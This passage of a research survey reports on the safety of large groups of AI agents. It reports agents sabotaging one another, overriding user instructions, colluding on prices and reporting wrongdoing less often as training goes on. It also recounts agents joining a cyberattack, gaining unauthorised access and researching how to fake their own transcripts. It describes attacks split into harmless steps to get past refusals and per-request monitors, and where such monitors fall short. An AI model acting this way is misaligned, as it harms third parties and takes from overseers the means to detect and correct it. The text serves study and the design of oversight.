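Ord's figures measure how well extra agents replace a longer train of thought in one agent, which isn't quite the same as measuring new ideas per researcher. They also cover only fairly short runs. Ord notes that once an agent fills its context, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, it has to start summarising its own earlier work. He suspects that a single agent gains less from further thinking after that, so large groups may do better relative to one agent on long projects.

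A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new model could take months. Forethought expects both obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily stop it, because better algorithms have repeatedly made experiments and training runs more efficient.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

If λ is constant, even at a value as low as 0.5, a laboratory could reach any growth rate by adding enough researchers. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He imagines a team trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. Productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

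He argues that today's tools limit how much research effort anyone can use at once. Research is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that divides their work and combines the results. If the tools let a laboratory use 1,000 agents, raising the number to 10,000 adds nothing, whatever λ was in smaller groups. Unlike the limit in Amdahl's law, this ceiling can rise as tools improve. As a small example, Cursor's new coordination software got far more out of the same models in the same time.

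Trammell expects the ceiling in AI research to have two causes. Some computations in an experiment or training run can't start until earlier ones finish, and extra chips can't shorten that sequence. The researchers also have to avoid duplicate plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

What happens after automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it makes no difference, and the standard model's prediction holds.
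- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion, partly because agents may be much easier to coordinate than people. New agents can start with the same weights and context as existing ones, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, but the ceiling could then bind again.

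Agents also won't leave to found a competitor, and their judgement about which experiments to run may improve much faster than a person's. They are currently much less varied than human teams, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers might learn to make agents more varied than any human team.

Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, and an exponent estimated from a small experiment can't show a ceiling beyond its largest group. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far those tools move the point at which extra agents stop helping. Fixing the period also helps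 separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, since the two effects are mixed together in long-run data.

### Speed and ability

Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that adding agents makes work faster but adds little ability to solve harder problems, and that the gains in ability shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He thinks even billions of copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

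His main evidence is a pair of charts, one for up to 100 agents and one for up to a billion. They compare curves drawn from experiments with those assumed by forecasters of an intelligence explosion. Each curve is scaled so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one. At a billion agents, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than the experimental ones.

Most of that gap comes from extrapolation. The table applies the same unit to three simple curves. On the logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount.

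| Curve | Gain with 100 agents | Gain with a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2 | 9 |
| Power law, λ = 0.5 | 4.2 | 14,600 |
| Power law, λ = 1 | 11 | 111 million |

The logarithmic curve and the power law at λ = 0.5 differ by a factor of about two with 100 agents and by a factor of 1,600 with a billion. Noise in a small experiment could easily hide the difference at 100 agents.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues in which the pass rate on software tasks rose logarithmically with the number of agents, up to 1,024. But a pass rate has a maximum, unlike the growth rate in the research equation, so this is weak evidence that research output flattens in the same way.

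Naam also draws on his earlier work on self-improving AI, where he reported that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.10. This supports his view that AI activity is a poor measure of progress. It is weaker evidence about groups of agents, because experiments also need chips and one good experiment can be worth many bad ones. In the same work, he estimated that the feedback loop in AI software is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which contradicts Forethought's conclusion.

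The best evidence against Naam comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), which tested teams of agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. The agents shared a directory but had no assigned roles. A communicating team solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size, and this advantage grew with team size. Teams could also reliably solve a task that no single agent could.

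If a team's advantage over independent agents grows with its size, its exponent is higher than theirs, but not necessarily above 1. If the independent agents have an exponent of 0.5, the team's advantage would have to double each time the team doubled in size for returns to be even linear. Success rates were also low, at most about 8%, and steep gains from such a low level may not last.

Park and colleagues also found gains on tasks closer to AI research. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, with 99.4% accuracy. The best single agent reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human entry was 2,461 bytes. But independent agents could do better when computing power was limited or progress was hard to measure. Much AI engineering has a clear measure of progress, such as training speed, but choosing a research direction usually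 does not.

Faster work alone would still speed up AI research, as long as the current models can find the next improvements. In the research equation, enough extra work always leads to the next idea. Naam's argument matters most if this is false and there are ideas that no number of copies of a given model could find. Even then, a better model might find them. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is unsure how much the limits on groups matter while the models keep improving.

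Naam accepts that his conclusion would have to change if agents became much better at dividing hard problems, though he suspects that the structure of machine-learning problems may prevent this. He regards newly released data from Anthropic as a natural experiment and has made predictions about it.

### A population threshold for agents that acquire computers

Forethought's feedback loop runs on a fixed stock of chips. Crawley and Tanaka model a different loop, in which misaligned agents (agents pursuing goals their developers did not intend) break into computers and use them to run more agents.

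In each round, a population of N agents makes one joint attempt to gain access to more computers. If it succeeds, the population grows by a fixed percentage. Whether or not it succeeds, the population loses a fixed percentage of its agents, for instance because someone shuts them down. Suppose a success adds 50% and each round removes 10%. The population then grows on average only if its chance of success is above 20%, the break-even value in Crawley and Tanaka's main example.

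If every agent acts alone, its chance of success is the same in a population of any size, so size has no effect on whether the population grows. Collaboration changes this because the chance of success, p(N), rises with the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree takes many times more work than the last, but solves a constant share of the cases that remain. If the agents' combined work grows in proportion to N, the chance of failure is:

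1 − p(N) = (1 − p(16)) × (N/16)^(−b)

The exponent b measures the gain from collaboration. (The paper calls it β.) In the example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and b is 0.035, so each doubling of the population lowers the chance of failure by only 2.4%. To break even, the chance of failure has to fall from 90% to 80%:

N = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A population of 400 agents would shrink and one of 500 would grow, even though the agents are identical. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in groups.

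Breaking even takes about 29 times as much useful work as 16 agents can do. If work grows in proportion to the number of agents, that requires 29 times as many agents, or 463. With sublinear returns, breaking even is still possible in this model but takes more agents. If work grows only as N^0.72, it takes 107 times as many, or 1,714. With the exponent of 1.15 that is typical of cities, it would take about 300 agents.

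A limit on the group's total work could remove it. In one version, where useful work levels off in large populations, no population can grow if b is below about 0.026. In another, agents in very large populations interfere with one another, and only populations of between 761 and 2,610 agents grow.

All of these thresholds come from a model with invented inputs, and Crawley and Tanaka do not offer them as estimates for real agents. Small changes in the inputs change the thresholds greatly. OpenAI has published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents on a test of writing software exploits. Fits to those results give values of b from 0.025, which would put the threshold at about 1,800 agents, to 0.069, which would put it at about 90. The test did not involve acquiring computers, however. The model also assumes that the supply of vulnerable computers never runs out and that a large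 population is no easier to detect than a small one.

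## Group behaviour that tests of single models miss

A test of one agent would not reveal a population threshold like the one in Crawley and Tanaka's model. Experiments with language models have found other group behaviour that such tests miss, including shared biases that no member has alone and safety checks that every member leaves to another member.

Adding agents can change how a group behaves. Interaction can also change behaviour in a group of any size, because agents react to one another or because each sees only its own part of a job. More training may change a group's behaviour even if the number of agents stays the same. Few studies vary only the number of agents, so few can isolate the effect of group size.

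### Biases that appear or reverse as a group grows

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tests groups of two to about 10,000 agents. The agents play a naming game. In each turn, two agents picked at random each choose one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and tries to maximise its own score. The instructions don't mention the rest of the group or ask for group-wide agreement, but nearly every group ends up using a single word.

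The agents in each group all ran on the same model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ-32B. The researchers used 11 pairs of words with known social associations, such as "man" and "woman". Running thousands of copies of a model would have cost too much, so they measured how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of encounters. Simulated agents then chose words with these probabilities, and the simulations closely matched runs with the actual models.

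An agent's individual bias is its preference before it has met anyone. In groups of 24, interaction changed this bias in different ways:

- Llama and GPT-4o agents that favoured "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that favoured it more strongly.
- Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that tended to settle on "African".
- Agents that preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that tended to settle on "gay".

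The direction also depended on the model. Individually, all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", 60% of groups of three settled on "African", as did 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and essentially all groups of 1,000. The result became certain at group sizes from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With Llama, the reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with four agents would have missed it.

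A large group can reverse a preference that a small group keeps, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent with no history picks word A 60% of the time, but an agent that has seen both words picks B 70% of the time. Two agents may both pick A at the start and stay with it. In a large group, some early pairs are bound to disagree, so more agents see both words and the group drifts towards B.

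For very large groups, Flint and colleagues describe this drift with an equation for x_k, the share of agents with history k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. The sum counts the agents that arrive at history k, and −x_k counts those that leave it. The equation has no random term, so a group with given starting preferences always reaches the same final state. For most models and word pairs, the whole group ends up agreeing on one particular word. In large Llama groups, two of the pairs ("old" and "young", "less" and "more") never produced full agreement.

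This is the clearest evidence that group size itself matters, but it comes from a very simple game. Any agent could meet any other, and no group mixed different models. Bias here means a gap between what agents prefer alone and what the group adopts, and such a gap need not conflict with human values. Groups still developed biases that grew with size when agents could give short reasons for their choices, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version.

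Despite these results, a group's behaviour may still be predictable from its members. The large simulations rely entirely on the responses of single agents. An ordinary bias test fails because it samples an agent's response once, with no history, and doesn't include any calculation of what happens when many such agents interact. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) takes the simulations' approach further by replacing each agent with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand responses. The resulting error shrinks as 1/√N if all agents react to the same figure, such as an inflation rate, but may not shrink at all if they react only to their neighbours.

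### How many agents can agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia looked for the size at which a group of AI agents can no longer agree (*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, such as "k" or "z". One agent at a time then sees a list of everyone else's choices and chooses again. The agents have no memory, get no reward and are not told to agree.

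In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly all of the models, the probability that an agent picks the first option follows a formula from the physics of magnets:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(F × m))

Here m is the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second, and F (β in the paper) is the "majority force", the strength of the pull towards the more popular option. If 60% of the group supports the first option, m is 0.2. At F = 1, the next agent picks that option 60% of the time, so the majority stays the same size on average. At F = 3, the agent picks it 77% of the time and the majority grows, while at F = 0.5 the agent picks it 55% of the time and the majority shrinks.

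Full agreement requires a stronger pull (F) in a larger group. Even when everyone agrees, each agent has a chance of about e^(−2F) of switching, so a group of N agents produces about N × e^(−2F) dissenters per round. That number is below one only if F exceeds ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, F also falls as the list of choices gets longer, so each model has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely.

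De Marzo and colleagues put that limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size they tried. The estimates for the largest groups are uncertain because they measured how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents take to agree in only one run. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

The researchers compare these limits with the roughly 200 people who can form a stable group without formal rules. Öz (2026) advises caution in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, because people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents saw only a list of choices. De Marzo told Öz that the results show one basic ingredient of coordination but don't show that the agents can work together on complex tasks.

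Group size has a different effect here than in the naming game, where larger groups nearly always agreed and were more certain to pick a particular word. Flint and colleagues point out that their agents meet one partner at a time and remember the result, while De Marzo's agents see the whole group at once. The effect of adding agents therefore depends on what each agent can see.

Following the majority can also lead a group to a position that its members would reject alone. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study by De Marzo and others with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on topics such as environmental policy. Groups of 50 often spent long periods holding a view that went against the agents' own preferences or safety training, because early exchanges had created a false majority. A few agents programmed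 never to change their view could bring the rest to adopt it, and the group kept the new view after the researchers removed those agents. These simulations used groups of one size, so they provide evidence about the effect of interaction but not the effect of the number of agents.

### Safety checks that nobody makes

A team can produce a less safe result than one agent even if its members never persuade one another of anything. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming job among eight coders. The coders in the standard team could not message one another, so the difference in safety comes mainly from splitting up the work. Team size never changed, so the study can't show whether larger teams are less safe.

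In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to choose between the two goals.

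Teams running Claude Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The pattern changed in the other programming task, a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on another, and more capable models do not reliably have smaller gaps.

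Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on patient data, so they found harmful results less often, and they were less likely to attempt a fix when they did find them. They stayed within their assigned tasks, which is often sensible but here left nobody in charge of the whole program.

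The statistics support this explanation for sepsis. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference fell to 4 points after accounting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. For the recommender, the link was consistent only in runs that used Opus 4.7. The evidence also depends on a language model that labelled the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels.

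Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat, mutual code review, and reviews focused on safety, but none of these worked reliably. Appointing a safety lead, a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file, worked better, but not for every model. The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. On the recommender, a gap of 8 points remained for Opus 4.6, and the other models had gaps of a few points at most. The two measures seem to work differently. The safety lead got agents to test and repair the program, while the specification made them more cautious without changing how often they tested it.

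Another test used ten consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams of 11 or 12 Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals that another model judged less ethical than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead closed the gap. Most newer models had smaller gaps.

### One agent for each user

Srinivasan's agents all had the same goals. In ordinary use, agents may act for different people who want the same computing time or the same appointment. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared groups in which each user has their own agent with a single coordinator that serves everyone. They built 77 scenarios in four settings:

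- 4 to 16 researchers share a token budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their fixes merged before a software release, but there isn't enough time to test them all.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine patients to make room.
- Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people make a joint food order or booking, and one of them has a special request.

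The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three settings. The agents in the groups could communicate.

| Setting | Measure | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
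| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For joint orders and bookings, coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as groups did. Coordinators start with an advantage in all these settings because one agent receives every request. The results therefore combine the losses from spreading information across agents with the effects of having separate agents for separate people.

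Communication helped in some settings and not in others. With the shared token budget, Opus 5 groups that could not communicate achieved only 7% of the best possible value. At the clinic, Opus 5 groups without messaging did better than groups with it, at 81% against 70% in the runs that allow a comparison. Agents at the clinic shared patient notes and a calendar, so even groups without messaging could pass on information.

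With the token budget, many agents in larger groups did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16, so the larger groups had fewer active agents on average, about 1.6 compared with 2.6. This looks like an effect of group size, but the tasks may explain part of it because the scenarios differed between sizes.

Some other failures happened because agents completed purchases before reading their messages. In the joint orders and bookings, the special request nearly always reached the agent that completed the purchase, but that agent had read it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With the rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without it.

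At the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Stricter instructions on booking and on using information from relatives raised the success rate of Opus 5 groups from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's original 84%. With the token budget, adding a lead agent improved results at every group size. When the leads were told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but groups of 16 did not.

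GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so a group can score high even when its agents treat individual users unfairly.

Groups can also fail because their members behave too much alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that shared resources. In one condition, all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and in another, each saw a different number. Across all 24 groups running a model called Sol, the two conditions used the same set of instructions and differed only in how the researchers assigned them to groups. The agents asked for resource A almost equally often, 160 and 158 times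 out of 216, so testing them one at a time would have shown almost no difference between the conditions. Yet no group with a common number completed all eight jobs, while nine groups with different numbers did.

Anthropic reports a more extreme case in which agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that kept submitting requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs.

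### Price collusion and conflicting instructions

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a market where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching public listings.

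Anthropic calls both results collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement. Sellers with the same costs can also arrive at the same price by competing, so how far the price stays above cost matters more than whether prices match. Both behaviours require other sellers, so they can't appear in a test of one agent. Anthropic does not compare the group sizes, so the experiment shows that interaction has an effect but not whether group size does.

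Interaction can also lead to conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models it tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, blocked one another's access and disguised their own programs. Each instruction was harmless by itself, and an agent working alone would have had no other agents to sabotage.

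The outcome of these conflicts depended on the model. Groups running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, although some agents first locked the others out. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never resolved. Even a peaceful settlement could bypass the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers then abandoned their instructions.

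### Fewer reports to human overseers during training

Group behaviour can change with training, as it did in Avalon-M1, the model trained to work as a small company. Zarov and colleagues trained it by giving every agent in an organisation credit for the group's total reward. They tested ten versions saved between training steps 50 and 200, and ran each scenario 30 times on each version. The scenarios are based on an incident in July 2026, when isolated agents coordinated through an improvised message board and none alerted a human.

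The agents kept refusing to do harm. None took control away from a human committee, although at least 88% considered it in their reasoning. None joined a cyberattack, even under pressure from other agents. When a company asked engineers to sign a falsified safety report, at least 99% refused at every stage of training. But reports to people outside the group changed a great deal:

| Scenario | What the researchers counted | Step 50 | Lowest level | Step 200 |
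|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | Runs with a report to an independent inspector | 100% | 7% or less, from step 100 | 7% or less |
| Cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 0%, from step 186 | 0% |
| Falsified safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38%, steps 165–170 | 53% |

Reporting fell and stayed down in the first two scenarios. In the third, it dipped, returned to 68% at step 190 and then fell slightly, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 is not statistically significant. Agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, even after reports had almost stopped. That share fell to 70% at step 200. The final three versions also faced pressure from a different version of the model, so their results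 are not fully comparable with earlier ones.

Zarov and colleagues found these changes by comparing successive versions of one model as training progressed. They did not test whether larger groups report less.

Cooperation between agents also changed during training. In a game where a group earns most if enough members take a risk together, the share of agents willing to take the risk fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but did not become more openly selfish. In a game where agents could give to a common fund, contributions peaked at 81% of what they could give, fell to 31%, then recovered to about half. When agents could punish those who gave too little, contributions stayed at 94% to 97%.

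Zarov and colleagues suspect that reports of wrongdoing declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside their group, but their experiments do not isolate this cause. Single agents also report wrongdoing less often when tasks are more complex or offer other options, so the decline may not depend on collective rewards. To test this, researchers could train single agents on the same tasks for the same number of steps, or train a second organisation with a reward for outside reports. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding such reports.

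## Evaluating, monitoring and regulating groups of agents

Developers still judge a model's risk mainly by testing the model itself. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The same judgement applies however many copies of the model a customer runs.

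Few system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, include tests of groups of agents. In August 2026, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found only two examples: some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. This may be changing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a section on swarms in his review of the November system card.

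### What a group test has to vary

Besides the model, a group's results depend on the number of agents, how they are connected, their token budget and their tools, so an evaluator has to vary all four. Some biases appear only above a certain group size, a star network helps with some tasks and hurts on others, and a group's advantage over a single agent can mostly disappear when both get the same number of tokens. The right tool can let a group succeed where it had failed, as it did for the first Fermat team.

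The evaluator also has to make sure that the agents in the independent baseline are in fact independent. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that those agents had created. An evaluator who counted these runs as separate attempts would have unknowingly measured a group.

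Testing all these combinations with large groups is expensive. Suppose an evaluator tests teams of 1,000 agents with three topologies, three token budgets and two sets of tools, for a total of 18 combinations. If the runs average two billion output tokens, as many as the November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took, testing each combination once costs $1.44 million at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. Detecting rare failures takes many more runs. If a failure occurs in one run in 20, an evaluator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That would cost about $4.7 million for a single combination, compared with about $4,700 for 59 runs of one agent writing two million tokens each.

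Outside evaluators also have limited access to models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release through an API, the type of connection the public uses, and with information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. A laboratory would use many copies of a model to automate its research, so a judgement like this has to include an estimate of what a group of copies can do.

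Investigating a group after an incident is also hard. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free API credits. They had to return twice, once partly to clarify how OpenAI had compiled the data and once to examine a more complete set of transcripts. At the price above, the same credits would pay for only five 1,000-agent runs. An outsider repeating a developer's group test would also need the developer's coordination software, since such software made a large difference in Cursor's experiment.

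### Whether testing one agent is enough

Much of this expense may be unnecessary if a group can do little that one agent running the same model can't. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, and one agent with enough time could in principle do every member's work in turn. If so, evaluators could give a single agent a very large token budget and treat its score as a good estimate of what a group can do.

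Several results support this. Given the same number of tokens, a single agent did nearly as well on mathematical proofs as the whole Avalon-M1 organisation. Anthropic found that communicating and independent agents used similar numbers of tokens per software flaw within the same directories. In the hidden-profile test, testing a single agent would have overestimated the groups' performance, which is safer than underestimating it.

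Nobody can run one agent long enough to match the number of tokens a large group uses. At 100 tokens a second, an agent would need about 230 days to write the two billion tokens of the November Fermat proof, and 41 years to write the 130 billion that OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes. An evaluator can extrapolate from shorter runs or divide the token budget among parallel agents. But parallel agents become a group if they share their results, and may miss any benefit of communication if they don't.

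The claim that the model sets the limit also has exceptions. Park and colleagues found a task that teams solved reliably and no single agent could. METR concludes that agents in the Hugging Face incident reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some put their own task at risk by taking part in experiments to produce information for the others. This behavior cannot appear when an agent is tested alone, because there are no other agents to help.

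The case for using single-agent tests to evaluate behaviour is even weaker. Anderson accepts that such tests might reveal the same worrying behaviour in one agent, but argues that they can't show how a swarm would develop. He also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents may not accept human correction even if each agent in it does. It would make sense to spend most of a testing budget on long single-agent runs, which are cheap to repeat, and keep group tests for tasks that are easy to divide among agents or settings where agents can influence one another.

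### Reading what 10,000 agents write

A monitor only has to read the messages that agents write, not watch all 50 million possible pairs in a group of 10,000 agents. If a person needs ten seconds to check a message, reading all 2.7 million from the Navier–Stokes run takes 7,500 hours. About 85 people working around the clock could have kept up during the 88-hour run.

The messages were a small part of the text, however. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 740 years of nonstop reading to finish all 130 billion tokens, so other models have to do most of the monitoring. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads, so one complete reading would cost about $1 million, a fifth of what it would cost to have the model write the same amount. A cheaper model could lower the cost, but it might miss more.

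Developers can reduce the load by filtering transcripts before reviewing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched 481 million transcripts after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. To find similar cases, a first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

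An earlier, quicker search covered about 141,000 transcripts, but it relied on AI agents to find the relevant ones and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. The wider search worked because internet access leaves traces that a simple program can look for, but collusion between agents may leave no such traces in any single transcript.

Monitors also need records that the agents can't alter. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and built working prototypes for faking records of their tool use. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers, but the same methods could mislead a safety monitor.

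The incident is poor evidence about how well monitoring works, because OpenAI had deliberately switched monitoring off for these tests. But Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without realising what it was, and that the agents later set it up again. He recommends building monitors on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor too.

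### Harmful work in harmless steps

Monitoring every request can still miss an attack if each request looks innocent. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group called GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. The hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks, which they passed to other Claude agents. This got the campaign past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

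A monitor that sees only one step of a project can miss an attack that it would notice across several steps. Suppose one project in 10,000 is an attack, and each step the monitor sees is twice as likely to occur in an attack as in ordinary programming. After one step, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 5,000, which gives the monitor little reason to stop it. Ten such steps, if each is independent evidence, multiply the original odds by 2^10, or 1,024. The chance is then about 1 in 11, which is high enough for a person to take a look.

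The monitor first has to identify which steps belong together. It can't check every combination, since 10,000 agents can form about 167 billion groups of three. Records of who sent messages to whom, or who edited the same file, narrow the search greatly, but they don't help if the only link is a person outside the system who hands out the tasks. Anderson cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent's record separately fails against attacks of this kind. To his knowledge, all current monitoring treats each record separately.

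At least one developer, Anthropic, has begun to look for misuse spread over many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes its system, which has been in public testing since November and is for business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not retain. The data stays in the customer's own cloud storage, which reduces the loss of privacy, one of the main objections to linking requests. But if an attacker spreads the steps of an attack over several accounts, or over models from several companies, each monitor could still have too few steps to detect it.

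### The safety layers around a team of 1,000

The November Fermat run combined several layers of protection, because Anthropic holds that no single layer is enough to contain a team of agents. Besides the sandboxes without internet access, Martin describes three:

- The only way out of each sandbox led through a gateway, which passed requests to the model, the shared code and the shared database.
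- A classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious ones, checked every command and file edit before it ran.
- A second monitor reviewed each of the team's actions afterwards.

The gateway matters most for a group because all communication between the agents had to pass through it, so the operators could watch one place instead of half a million possible pairs. It also gives agents that need to share work an approved way to do so, which leaves them less reason to look for another way than complete isolation would. However, an approved database can carry harmful ideas as well as useful ones.

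Martin calls the run a toy experiment and concludes that teams can achieve ambitious goals "within carefully designed safety boundaries". The finished proof supports this, since the layers left the team enough freedom to do the work. It is weaker evidence that the layers can contain agents, because the team's well-defined mathematical task gave them no obvious reason to leave their machines. Testing the boundaries would require a team that is trying to get past them.

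The layers also suit some work better than others. Agents can write a proof without live internet access, but they need it to do market research or maintain a website. Like any other monitor, a classifier that examines one command at a time has difficulty detecting harm that is spread over many commands.

### Responsibility when no agent made the decision

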